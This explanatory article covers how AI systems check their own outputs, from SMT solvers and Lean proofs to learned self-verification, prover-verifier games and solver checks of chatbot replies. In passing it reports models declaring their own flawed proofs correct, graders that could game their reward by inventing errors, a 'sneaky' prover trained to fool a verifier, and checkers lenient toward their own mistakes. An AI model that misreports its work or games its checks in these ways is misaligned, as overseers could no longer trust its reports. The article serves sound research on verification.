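# Can AI systems check their own outputs with logic and formal proof? Neurosymbolic methods, formal semantics and the limits of verification

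## What does it mean for an AI system to check its own output?

An AI system checks its own output when part of the system tests an answer before a person or another program relies on it. The test can be as loose as asking the same model whether the answer is right, or as strict as a mathematical proof that a small program checks step by step. Work on strict tests draws on two fields older than today's language models. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with programs that follow explicit rules. Formal verification uses logic to prove that hardware or software meets a written requirement.

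The problem of factoring 8,051 can introduce most of the vocabulary of both fields. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls being given it in a school mathematics contest around 1960, with five minutes and no calculator. He spent the first minutes looking for a clever method, started dividing too late, and did not find the answer, 83 × 97, in time.

### Neural networks and language models

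A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers as input. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, adds further constants, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The function is usually written f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. During training, an algorithm gradually changes the weights until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. No programmer writes the rule that the finished network follows, which is the main reason it is hard to prove anything about it.

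A language model is a neural network whose input is a text, cut into words or pieces of words that engineers call tokens. Its output is a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer a = t₁ … t_L to a question q is therefore a product:

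p(a | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × p(t_L | q, t₁, …, t_{L−1})

Suppose that a model, asked for the factors of 8,051, gives "83 × 97" a probability of 0.7 and "87 × 93" a probability of 0.1. The wrong answer will turn up about one time in ten, and it looks right because 87 × 93 is 8,091, which is close to 8,051. The weights may well encode something close to multiplication, but the sampling step does not test the product. A network that computes a probability distribution over outcomes can predict an outcome that breaks a known constraint, which *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) lists among the basic limits of neural networks.

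### Symbolic systems, and how they join to networks

A symbolic system stores knowledge as explicit expressions and derives new ones by fixed rules. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Barua, 2026) gives the textbook example. From the fact Human(Socrates) and the rule ∀x (Human(x) → Mortal(x)), which reads "for every x, if x is human then x is mortal", the system derives Mortal(Socrates). Anyone can inspect each step. But somebody has to write the facts and rules, and such systems work poorly when knowledge is incomplete, noisy or expressed in ordinary language.

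Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, sorted the ways of combining the two into six types in *The Third AI Summer* (2022):

1. A network takes symbols such as words as input and gives symbols as output. An ordinary language model is of this type.
2. A symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. The Go program AlphaGo searches a tree of moves and uses networks to evaluate positions.
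3. A network turns raw input, such as a picture, into symbols, and a symbolic reasoner works on those.
4. A network learns from training data into which symbolic rules have gone, for instance worked examples in algebra.
5. A network has logical rules built into its structure.
6. A network contains a symbolic reasoner, or can call one in the middle of its work.

Kautz's types describe how a system's parts connect. A system can check an answer only if a symbolic part examines it after the network has produced it. Building rules into the training objective is no substitute because, as Belle and Marcus point out, the trained network may still violate them. Kautz's sixth type allows a check of the finished answer, and he has since moved in that direction. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes his project as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning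 tools. The field's boundaries are open to dispute, and Belle and Marcus leave undecided whether a language model with a Python interpreter is neurosymbolic in the same sense as one with a logic solver.

### What a formula or a program means

A rule-following program needs an exact account of what its expressions mean, which logicians and computer scientists call a formal semantics. For sentences, this account usually consists of truth conditions. The rule about Socrates is true in a given situation if everything in the set that "Human" picks out is also in the set that "Mortal" picks out. Whether the formula x × y = 8,051 is true depends on the values assigned to x and y. It is true when x = 83 and y = 97, and false when x = 87 and y = 93.

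A program's formal semantics defines what each instruction computes, which can differ from what the notation suggests. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* uses the plus sign as an example. Languages such as Java store a whole number in 32 binary digits, so 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ comes out as −2³¹ instead of 2³¹. Multiplication wraps round too, so a Java program that tests proposed factors of 8,051 with 32-bit integers will accept 3 and 1,431,658,449. Their true product is 4,294,975,347, which is 8,051 plus 2³², and Java discards the 2³². A reader who takes "×" to mean ordinary multiplication would wrongly judge this program to be a correct checker.

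### Specifications, soundness and completeness

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of the property that an output, program or network must have. The specification "two whole numbers whose product is 8,051" accepts the trivial answer 1 × 8,051, so a better version also requires both numbers to be greater than 1. If the user wanted prime factors, that version is still too weak in general, because for 60 it would accept 4 × 15. No checker can correct a specification that leaves out part of what the user wanted, because it compares the answer only with the specification and has no access to what the user had in mind.

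A checker is sound if every output it accepts meets the specification, and complete if it accepts every output that does. Neither property is useful alone, because, as Meyer notes in *Soundness and completeness*, a checker that rejects every case is sound and one that accepts every case is complete. Multiplying the two numbers exactly and testing that both exceed 1 is sound and complete for the improved specification of the 8,051 problem. For harder properties, designers often have to give up some soundness or completeness. Meyer would give up some completeness, arguing that false alarms do less damage than missed errors. This advice suits an AI system whose user will act on whatever passes the check, but a checker that rejects most correct answers leaves the system with few answers to give.

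Two sorts of software do most of the symbolic checking in this field. One is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true together. The best known is Z3, from Microsoft Research. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* illustrates the method with two constraints, that a is not at least 3 and that a is either at least 3 or at least 5. The solver first ignores the arithmetic and looks for a way to label each inequality true or false that satisfies the logic. Here, "at least 3" must be false and "at least 5" true. A second component, which handles arithmetic, finds that no number fits those labels. The solver adds this conflict to the constraints and searches again. No other labelling works, so the constraints are unsatisfiable.

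The same tools can prove general claims by searching for a counterexample. To show that 83 is prime, one uses the solver to search for two whole numbers between 2 and 82 whose product is 83. If the solver correctly reports that no such pair exists, 83 is prime. If a claim is false, the solver may return a counterexample.

A proof assistant handles statements that are harder to settle by automatic search. Lecture notes from MIT describe Lean, a widely used proof assistant, as both a programming language and a tool for constructing and verifying formal proofs. A person or a program supplies the proof, and a small core called the kernel checks each step. In the contest, Pomerance missed that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Every odd composite number is a difference of two squares in this way, because ab = (½(a + b))² − (½(a − b))². Multiplying out examples can't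 establish this for infinitely many numbers, but a short proof can.

Every such result rests on a trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the trusted base for seL4, an operating-system core with a machine-checked correctness proof. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and hardware that works as advertised. The proof also depends on the logic being consistent and on the proof assistant having checked the proof correctly, but seL4's developers advise worrying about the code and hardware first. The trusted base also includes the specification. According to the Lean manual, checking a theorem is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended informal meaning.

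### Finding an answer and checking it

Self-checking is attractive because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Someone who factors 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes succeeds at the twenty-third attempt, but checking the result takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get larger. Pomerance reports that a 129-digit number, estimated in the 1970s to be safe for 40 quadrillion years, was factored in 1994 with a method called the quadratic sieve. Checking the factors still took one multiplication. He adds that a claimed factor is easy to check whatever method produced it, so one can manage without a theorem that the method works in general. Self-checking is promising for language models because an unreliable source of answers can be good enough if a reliable check follows.

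Some answers can be checked quickly only if they come with extra information. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of large primes. Proving that such a number is prime takes a lot of computation, but this can produce a certificate, a record that lets others confirm the result quickly. Certificates also exist for the optimal solutions of some optimisation problems. Cook notes that showing a problem has no solution is usually harder, because it is difficult to know when one has searched enough.

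Checking an answer is often no easier than producing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts Sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check, with the addition of two 900-digit numbers, where checking amounts to doing the sum again. An essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a proposed diet would take years to test. A contributor to the online discussion *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* attributes much of the difficulty to requiring that a verifier work for any input, including inputs an adversary has chosen to fool it. The standard example is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it stops.

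### What is under check, and what does the checking

Checking a single output is the easiest of the tasks called verification. The checker tests only whether this answer, 83 × 97, meets the specification. The result does not depend on how the network arrived at the answer, and a pass gives no information about the next one.

Checking a network differs from checking a single output because the claim concerns its behaviour over a set of inputs, such as that it factors every four-digit composite number correctly. A tester could try all the four-digit numbers if the wording of the question were fixed and there were no random sampling. Most sets of interest are too large for that. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible black-and-white images of just 16 by 16 pixels, so a verifier has to reason from the weights about large regions of inputs at once.

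When an AI system acts in the world, the property to be proved concerns events outside the computer. An agent may factor 8,051 correctly and then write the result into the wrong customer's record. Proving that it never does this requires a formal model of the database, the network connection and everything else its actions affect, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. A drone is a harder case. Regehr, a computer scientist who writes about software verification, said he knew of no clear way to formalise "never enters a no-fly zone" in a model that accurately represents the drone's aerodynamics, engine, sensors and computers.

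The checker can also vary, and may be the same model that gave the answer. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested this on small open models by showing each model its own answer to a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to "True" as the next token. Phalod then measured how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one, which would be 0.5 by chance. On hard school science questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights reached 0.886, compared with 0.555 for a confidence score taken from the probabilities of the answer itself. On questions built around common misconceptions, the much smaller TinyLlama scored 0.363, which is below chance. Much larger models may do better, but the measurement would still be a frequency on a particular set of questions.

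The checker may also be another learned model, trained or prompted to judge answers. It may share some, but not necessarily all, of the blind spots of the model it checks, and its reliability again depends on how often the answers it accepts are correct. The share of accepted answers that turn out to be correct can be called *measured soundness*. Plain accuracy also counts rejections. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing the knowledge of language models back to their training data, defines "self-verify accuracy" as the proportion of all verdicts, favourable or not, that match the truth. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and the checker accepts all 100, its accuracy is 90 per cent even though it caught none of the 10 errors.

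A symbolic program is the remaining option. If the program is sound and its trusted base is correct, every answer it accepts meets the specification, including answers unlike any its developers tried. No test score can give that assurance. The 32-bit multiplication program shows that a symbolic checker can also be unsound, but its fault is in a few lines of code with an exactly defined meaning, so a programmer can find and correct it.

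Researchers use "self-verification" for several of these combinations. Phalod uses it to mean that a model judges its own single answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses it for a skill that a model learns by training to verify its own solutions, and reports that the trained model can also assess other models' solutions. A neurosymbolic system that sends its answers to a solver or proof assistant also verifies itself, if "itself" means the whole system. When a language model proposes the factors 83 × 97 and a calculator in the same product confirms them, the assurance comes from the calculator and would be the same if a person had proposed them.

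## Can a language model check its answers without a symbolic checker?

Most questions people ask language models cannot be settled by a calculator or solver. The only automatic check for these questions is another run of a language model, either the one that answered or a different one. Researchers began to measure how well this works around 2023, and some concluded from the early results that it could not work at all.

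### Early tests of self-correction

By 2023 several papers had reported that a model improves its answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these experiments had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. They had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again, both with and without this help. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent with the help. Without it, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5 to 74.7 per cent and GPT-4 from 95.5 to 89.0. The largest drop was on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and being asked to review its answer may have pushed the model towards one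 of them.

Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. Two rounds of debate, which take nine responses, scored 83.0 per cent on the arithmetic problems, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2 per cent. The benefit of debate therefore seems to have come from having more answers to compare rather than from the criticism.

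Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose tasks that a program can check exactly, so that they could replace the model's own judgement with the program's. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player assigns colours to points so that no two connected points share a colour. Blocksworld requires a plan for stacking blocks in a given arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the objects and actions disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution and then, in a separate query, judged whether it was correct. If GPT-4 judged it incorrect, the researchers included its criticism in the next request, for up to 15 rounds.

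| Task | One answer, no check | GPT-4 checks itself | Exact program checks, says only right or wrong | 15 fresh attempts, exact program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking made the results worse on every task except Blocksworld. Checking with the exact program improved results on all four, and did about as well when GPT-4 tried again each time without seeing its earlier attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism matters little. That fits the results on three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld a program that identified the first error raised the score from 60 to 87 per cent.

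Graph colouring went badly because the loop kept discarding good answers. When tested on 500 proposed colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4 per cent of the time, mostly because it rejected nearly everything and most of the proposals were wrong. Only 5 of the 30 colourings it accepted were correct, so its measured soundness was 17 per cent.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) used these results to propose a design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The language model only suggests candidate plans, and a set of external critics tests each one and reports any faults back to the model. If the critics are sound, any plan that leaves the loop meets the requirements they test, however poor the model's judgement. The loop cannot find a plan that the model never suggests, so its completeness depends on the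 model. The main drawback is that somebody has to supply the critics. A solver can serve as one if the question can be put into logic, but nobody has an exact program for judging an argument written in ordinary prose.

### Training models to find errors

Kambhampati and colleagues saw no reason to expect a model to produce relevant criticism if its training data contained correct material but no corrections. Later work has added corrections to the training data, though careful prompting alone also worked better than the 2023 experiments would suggest.

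*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop that uses existing models to solve the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest that requires full written proofs. The model writes a solution and tries to improve it. It then gets a different prompt to act only as a grader and list errors and gaps. The model can review this list and remove mistaken complaints before it revises the solution. The loop accepts a solution only if it passes five separate gradings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six problems. When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the one they judged best, they scored between 21 and 38 per cent. The improvement comes from the whole loop, including a great deal of extra computation. Huang and Yang report no measurements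 of the grader alone, only their impression that it seldom misses a critical error.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score and s′ the grader's. A grader could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score while reporting errors that do not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors are real and justify the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by this judgement. The average quality of the grader's reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

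The model that wrote the proofs had the weakness found in 2023. It tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them. Shao and colleagues therefore made it attach an assessment to every proof and, for properly formatted responses, set its reward to

R = 0.76 × S + 0.24 × A

where S is the grader's score for the proof and A measures how accurate and well founded the attached assessment is. A worthless proof with an honest assessment can earn 0.24. The same proof with a claim of perfection earns nothing, and a correct proof that the model recognises as correct can earn 1.

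For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs, checks each of them 64 times, and revises the best until one passes all 64 checks or the search reaches its limit. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems in the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Because the same model wrote and checked these proofs, the results are good evidence that language models can usefully criticise their own work. However, the contests contain too few problems to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass all 64 checks.

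### How often models accept flawed proofs

Models look less reliable in larger tests. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 machine-written proofs in university mathematics, keeping those on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, and had mathematicians label each one. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96 per cent of the valid proofs but also 62 per cent of the flawed ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted only 27 per cent of the flawed proofs but rejected 21 per cent of the valid ones, nearly always because it mistook a conventional omission or choice of notation for an error. The proofs were chosen to be hard to judge, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower.

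A model can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5's success rate on flawed proofs fell from 73 to 55 per cent when Kong and colleagues also required its explanation to agree with the experts'. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled expert-annotated errors in fields including medicine, science, law and programming to measure this gap between reaching the right verdict and identifying the right reason. They argue that a judge's correct verdicts give less reason to trust it on new problems if nobody knows whether it found the actual error.

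Self-checking also works better on some types of error than others. *Discover and Prove* (2026), a paper on a system that solves competition problems before proving the answers in Lean, reports that self-checking reduced minor computational errors in algebra and number theory from nine to four. It did little for combinatorics problems that the model had misread, presumably because the model misreads them again when checking. Detecting an error also doesn't ensure that the model will correct it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judging how one sentence bears on another detected its mistakes at a modest rate, and its stated confidence did not predict whether the revised answer would be right.

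### When the checker shares the generator's mistakes

The value of a check depends mostly on how many wrong answers it rejects. Suppose a generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and the checker accepts 95 per cent of the right ones, or 760. If it also accepts 30 per cent of the 200 wrong answers, or 60, then 92.7 per cent of the 820 accepted answers are right. But if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the generator and accepts 80 per cent of the wrong answers, or 160, then only 82.6 per cent of the 920 accepted answers are right, which is hardly better than the 80 per cent without a check.

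In general, if p is the share of the generator's answers that are right, and the checker accepts a fraction a of right answers and b of wrong ones, then

measured soundness = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Shared blind spots raise b and leave a unchanged, so a test on right answers will not reveal them. A test on another model's mistakes will not reveal them either, because it would put b at 30 per cent when b is 80 per cent for the mistakes the checker needs to catch.

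*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured this effect on questions about medical images. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was overall and how convincing each model's errors were, it found that all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher. A checker that accepts 30 per cent of other models' errors would accept about 50 per cent of its own at the low end of that range and about 79 per cent at the high end. The worked case is therefore close to the worst of the six models.

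An obvious remedy is to have a different model check the answer. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. A proof-writing program solved 54 per cent of them when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55 per cent on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers then had one model criticise the other's proof eight times, and submitted the critic's own proof instead if no more than half of the critiques were favourable. This raised the score to 71 per cent, close to the 72.3 per cent that a perfect choice between the two proofs would have achieved. A model's critiques of its own proof were less informative. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own work, repeated critiques were unanimous in 93 per cent of cases, so they did little to distinguish sound proofs from faulty ones. All these scores come from an automated grader,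 also a Gemini model, which compared the answers with the published proofs and agreed with human experts a little over 90 per cent of the time.

Not every study finds such a bias. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own proofs about as accurately as those of OpenAI's o3, scoring 0.91 on its own and 0.89 on o3's. But o3 scored 0.81 on its own proofs and 0.92 on Gemini's. Accuracy counts both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs, so these scores don't show whether either model is lenient towards its own proofs. The bias probably varies with the task and the model.

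An independent checker can be a small, inexpensive model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10 per cent less accurate than leading models at judging competition proofs, though up to 25 per cent less consistent. Specialised prompts removed much of the difference.

Checking a proof several times with the same model helps less than independent checks would. Kong and colleagues trained a grader that accepted 23 per cent of flawed proofs in a single pass. When they required eight favourable verdicts, 15 per cent of the flawed proofs still got through. If the grader's mistakes were independent across passes, fewer than one in 100,000 would have. The test used only 94 proofs, but sampling error cannot account for a difference of that size. The grader misses some flaws nearly every time.

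### Training answers to be checkable

A generator can also learn to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to do this on school arithmetic problems. In their game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller model (the verifier) judges them. Each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then train the prover to convince the verifier, rewarding it for correct solutions in its "helpful" role and for incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. They add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier learns from errors that were optimised to fool it.

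Kirchner and colleagues define the goal using two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, completeness and soundness. The game is complete if the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts every solution. It is sound if no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. They prove that the game can have both properties exactly when it has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and neither side could gain by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but real language models are a much narrower class, and training is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently. The experiments therefore measured approximate versions of both properties.

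Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, even by attacks unlike those used in training. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. A prover trained only to be correct solved more problems than one also trained to write legible solutions, but people found its solutions harder to check. The method also needs training problems with known answers, which limits its use on unsolved questions.

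### Why a learned check gives no guarantee

Learned checking is most useful when errors are local, such as an arithmetic slip, and the checker is a different model with measured error rates on similar material. It can then improve answers a great deal. For written proofs, it is often the only automatic check available. Phalod recommends testing self-verification on the intended task before relying on it, which is sensible advice for any learned checker.

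The error rates found in such a test may not hold for other answers, and a wrong answer is more likely to get past a learned checker when a system searches for one that passes. The search in *DeepSeekMath-V2* can generate up to about 8,000 proofs for one problem. If one wrong proof in 1,000 could pass all the checks, a search through 8,000 wrong proofs would almost certainly find one that passes, and the system would present it as verified. The contest results suggest that the real rate was much lower, but a search over more candidates or harder problems could still find such a proof. If the checker were a sound program, no wrong proof would pass, however many the search tried.

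## How does a solver check a language model's answer?

An SMT solver can test an answer about refunds, taxes or an agent's permitted actions once the rules and the answer are written in logic. In Kambhampati and colleagues' proposed design, somebody had to supply a critic for each kind of task. Since 2023, researchers have tried to use language models for much of that work. The model translates the text into logic, which the solver then uses to do the deduction.

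### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose an airline refunds passengers whose flight is cancelled or delayed by more than three hours, unless they accepted rebooking. A passenger asks a chatbot about a late flight, and it replies, "Your flight was delayed four hours, so you will get a refund."

To check this reply, a language model first splits it into a fact about the case (the delay was four hours) and a claim that is supposed to follow (a refund is due). It then translates the rule, the fact and the claim into formulas that share one vocabulary:

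refund ↔ (cancelled ∨ delay > 3) ∧ ¬rebooked

delay = 4

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The claim is simply "refund".

The program next uses the solver to check whether the opposite of the claim, ¬refund, is consistent with the rule and the fact. If it is not, the claim must be true whenever the rule and the fact are, and the solver has proved it. Here, the solver finds a consistent case, in which the passenger accepted rebooking and gets no refund. The program then checks whether the claim itself is consistent with the rule and the fact. It is, because the passenger may have declined rebooking. The solver can therefore neither prove nor refute the chatbot's answer, which depends on whether the passenger accepted rebooking, and nobody gave the chatbot that information.

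Finally, the program returns the verdict to the language model together with the two cases the solver found. The model can ask the passenger about rebooking, look up the booking, or change its reply to "You will get a refund if you did not accept rebooking", which the solver can prove. The verdict depends on what else is known:

| Known besides the four-hour delay | Can "refund" be true? | Can "refund" be false? | Verdict |
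|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Possible, not proved |
| The passenger declined rebooking | Yes | No | Proved |
| The passenger accepted rebooking | No | Yes | Contradicted |
| Another record gives the delay as two hours | No | No | The facts conflict |

The last row shows why a checker also has to test the facts for consistency. A delay cannot be both four hours and two hours, so the solver would "prove" from these facts both that a refund is due and that it is not.

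A proof assistant handles the first row less well than an SMT solver. *VeriLogic* (2026), a method for training models to reason logically, gives the proof assistant Lean one proof to check for the claim and another for its negation. It has no formal statement to prove for the verdict "unknown", so that verdict rests on the model's informal reasoning. Failing to find either proof does not show that neither exists. An SMT solver establishes that the answer is "unknown" by producing one case in which the claim is true and one in which it is false.

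Searching for such cases is most useful when several rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park that charges $37.50 for entry. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors may pay up to half the price in credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 per cent off. A 10 per cent tax applies to the final expense. A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough, and calculating the price without credits seems to confirm it, since the total is $35.75. The solver found that if the senior buys $15 of credits for $9, the total is $35.34, even with the smaller discount. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both judged the chatbot's answer valid.

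### How reliable the verdicts are

Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, are the forerunners of most current designs. In both, a language model translates a whole problem into logic and a symbolic solver works out the answer. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model so it can repair its formulas. LINC generates several translations and takes the majority verdict. In *VERGE*, Singh, Cassel and colleagues (2026) reran both with newer models. On FOLIO, a collection of logical arguments in English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.4 per cent when it reasoned in ordinary language, 71.6 per cent with Logic-LM and 65.2 per cent with LINC. Adding a solver barely helped a model that already reasoned fairly well, and translation mistakes could cancel the benefit.

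Later systems therefore test the translation more thoroughly. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes using the solver to check whether the translated rules can all be true together, since a contradiction may point to a mistake. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) tests the formulas on concrete cases that the language model generates, and reports near-perfect precision. Neither test can establish that a formula has the same meaning as the original sentence.

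The most detailed measurements come from Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service from Amazon that An and colleagues built and tested. It translates a company's policy into logical formulas once, before any answers arrive. Experts can take their time reviewing these rules, because only the answers need a quick check. When an answer arrives, three language models translate it independently. The solver compares the translations by meaning, so differently written formulas can still agree. By default, the service gives no verdict on a claim unless all three translations support the same reading of it.

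An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, of which 377 were valid. They ran each pair three times, and used policies that no person had reviewed. They report "soundness" above 99 per cent, but define soundness as 1 − w/n, where w is the number of wrong approvals and n is the number of all decisions, including rejections. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, but chose it because companies that run chatbots want to know how often any given request will lead to a wrong approval. Measured soundness, the share of approved answers that were right, is lower:

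| Checker | Soundness as An and colleagues define it | Measured soundness | Valid answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three verdicts agree | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Language model as judge, one verdict after extended reasoning | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
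| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |

With three translations, the service approved 179 answers, 10 of which were wrong. It confirmed only about 15 per cent of the valid answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging answers directly after extended reasoning, confirmed nearly four times as many valid answers. Its approvals were slightly less reliable, but the difference is within sampling error. On this test, the solver made the system more cautious without clearly making its approvals more reliable than a good model's. LINC was more cautious still, mostly because it produced no formulas in 696 of 1,689 attempts.

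The wrong answers in the test were also artificial. An and colleagues made most of them by editing right answers, for instance by deleting a condition or changing "yes" to "no". They caution that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes.

A sound solver should approve no wrong answers, so the mistakes must come mainly from the translated policy or answer. Human review of the translated policy reduces them. An and colleagues show this with an airline's real refund policy. The policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then makes exceptions, including one for passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned both the denial and this exception into absolute rules. When a test question described a passenger refused boarding, the solver reported that the facts contradicted the policy and identified the two conflicting rules.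 A person could then add the exception.

After several hours of such repairs, the service confirmed 20 of 44 valid answers instead of 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. This beats every result in the table, but with only 20 approvals, the true error rate could plausibly exceed 10 per cent. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while repairing the policy. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and requires three calls to a language model.

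### Missing premises and vague claims

Most answers leave out something the reader is supposed to know, so a strict check rejects them. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to supply the missing premises. Its system translates a model's written reasoning into logic one step at a time and uses Z3 to test whether each step follows from what is already established. If a step neither follows from nor contradicts what is established, a language model looks for a supporting premise in the source document or in common sense, and Z3 tests the step again.

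In one example, the language model concludes that Charlie, who was born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. The solver cannot derive this from the birth year alone because it has no information about how ages work. The language model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth, and the solver can then derive the conclusion.

The premises make a large difference to coverage. Without them, between 0.6 and 3.3 per cent of the reasoning passed, depending on the test. With them, the results were:

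| Test | Reasoning that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (LegalBench-SARA) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass was informative for logic problems but hardly changed the odds for biomedical questions. This is probably because the logic problems state all the premises the reasoner needs, whereas the language model has to supply some of the premises for a biomedical answer. In the refund case, the model could take "the passenger declined rebooking" from the booking record or just assume it, and Z3 would accept the conclusion either way. VeriCoT lists its premises so that a reader can object to them, and it can have another language model judge them. On tax law, that model found 84 per cent of the common-sense premises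 acceptable. As Feng and colleagues say, the system proves that the translated reasoning follows from the premises but cannot guarantee that either is correct.

Some claims are too vague for a solver to check, whatever premises it is given. A policy might promise a refund for an "unreasonable" delay, for example, and no formula settles which delays are unreasonable. VERGE, a system built by Singh and colleagues, sorts claims by type. It sends mathematical, logical and temporal claims to Z3, and has a panel of language models vote on vague, probabilistic and common-sense ones. A language model does the sorting, and it classified 94 per cent of 54 test claims correctly.

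Both parts of the system contributed to its accuracy. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, VERGE solved 91.0 per cent of a set of logic-grid puzzles, but this fell to 70.2 per cent when the vote replaced the solver. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions from many fields, its score fell from 30.5 to 15.2 per cent when Singh and colleagues made it translate every claim into logic.

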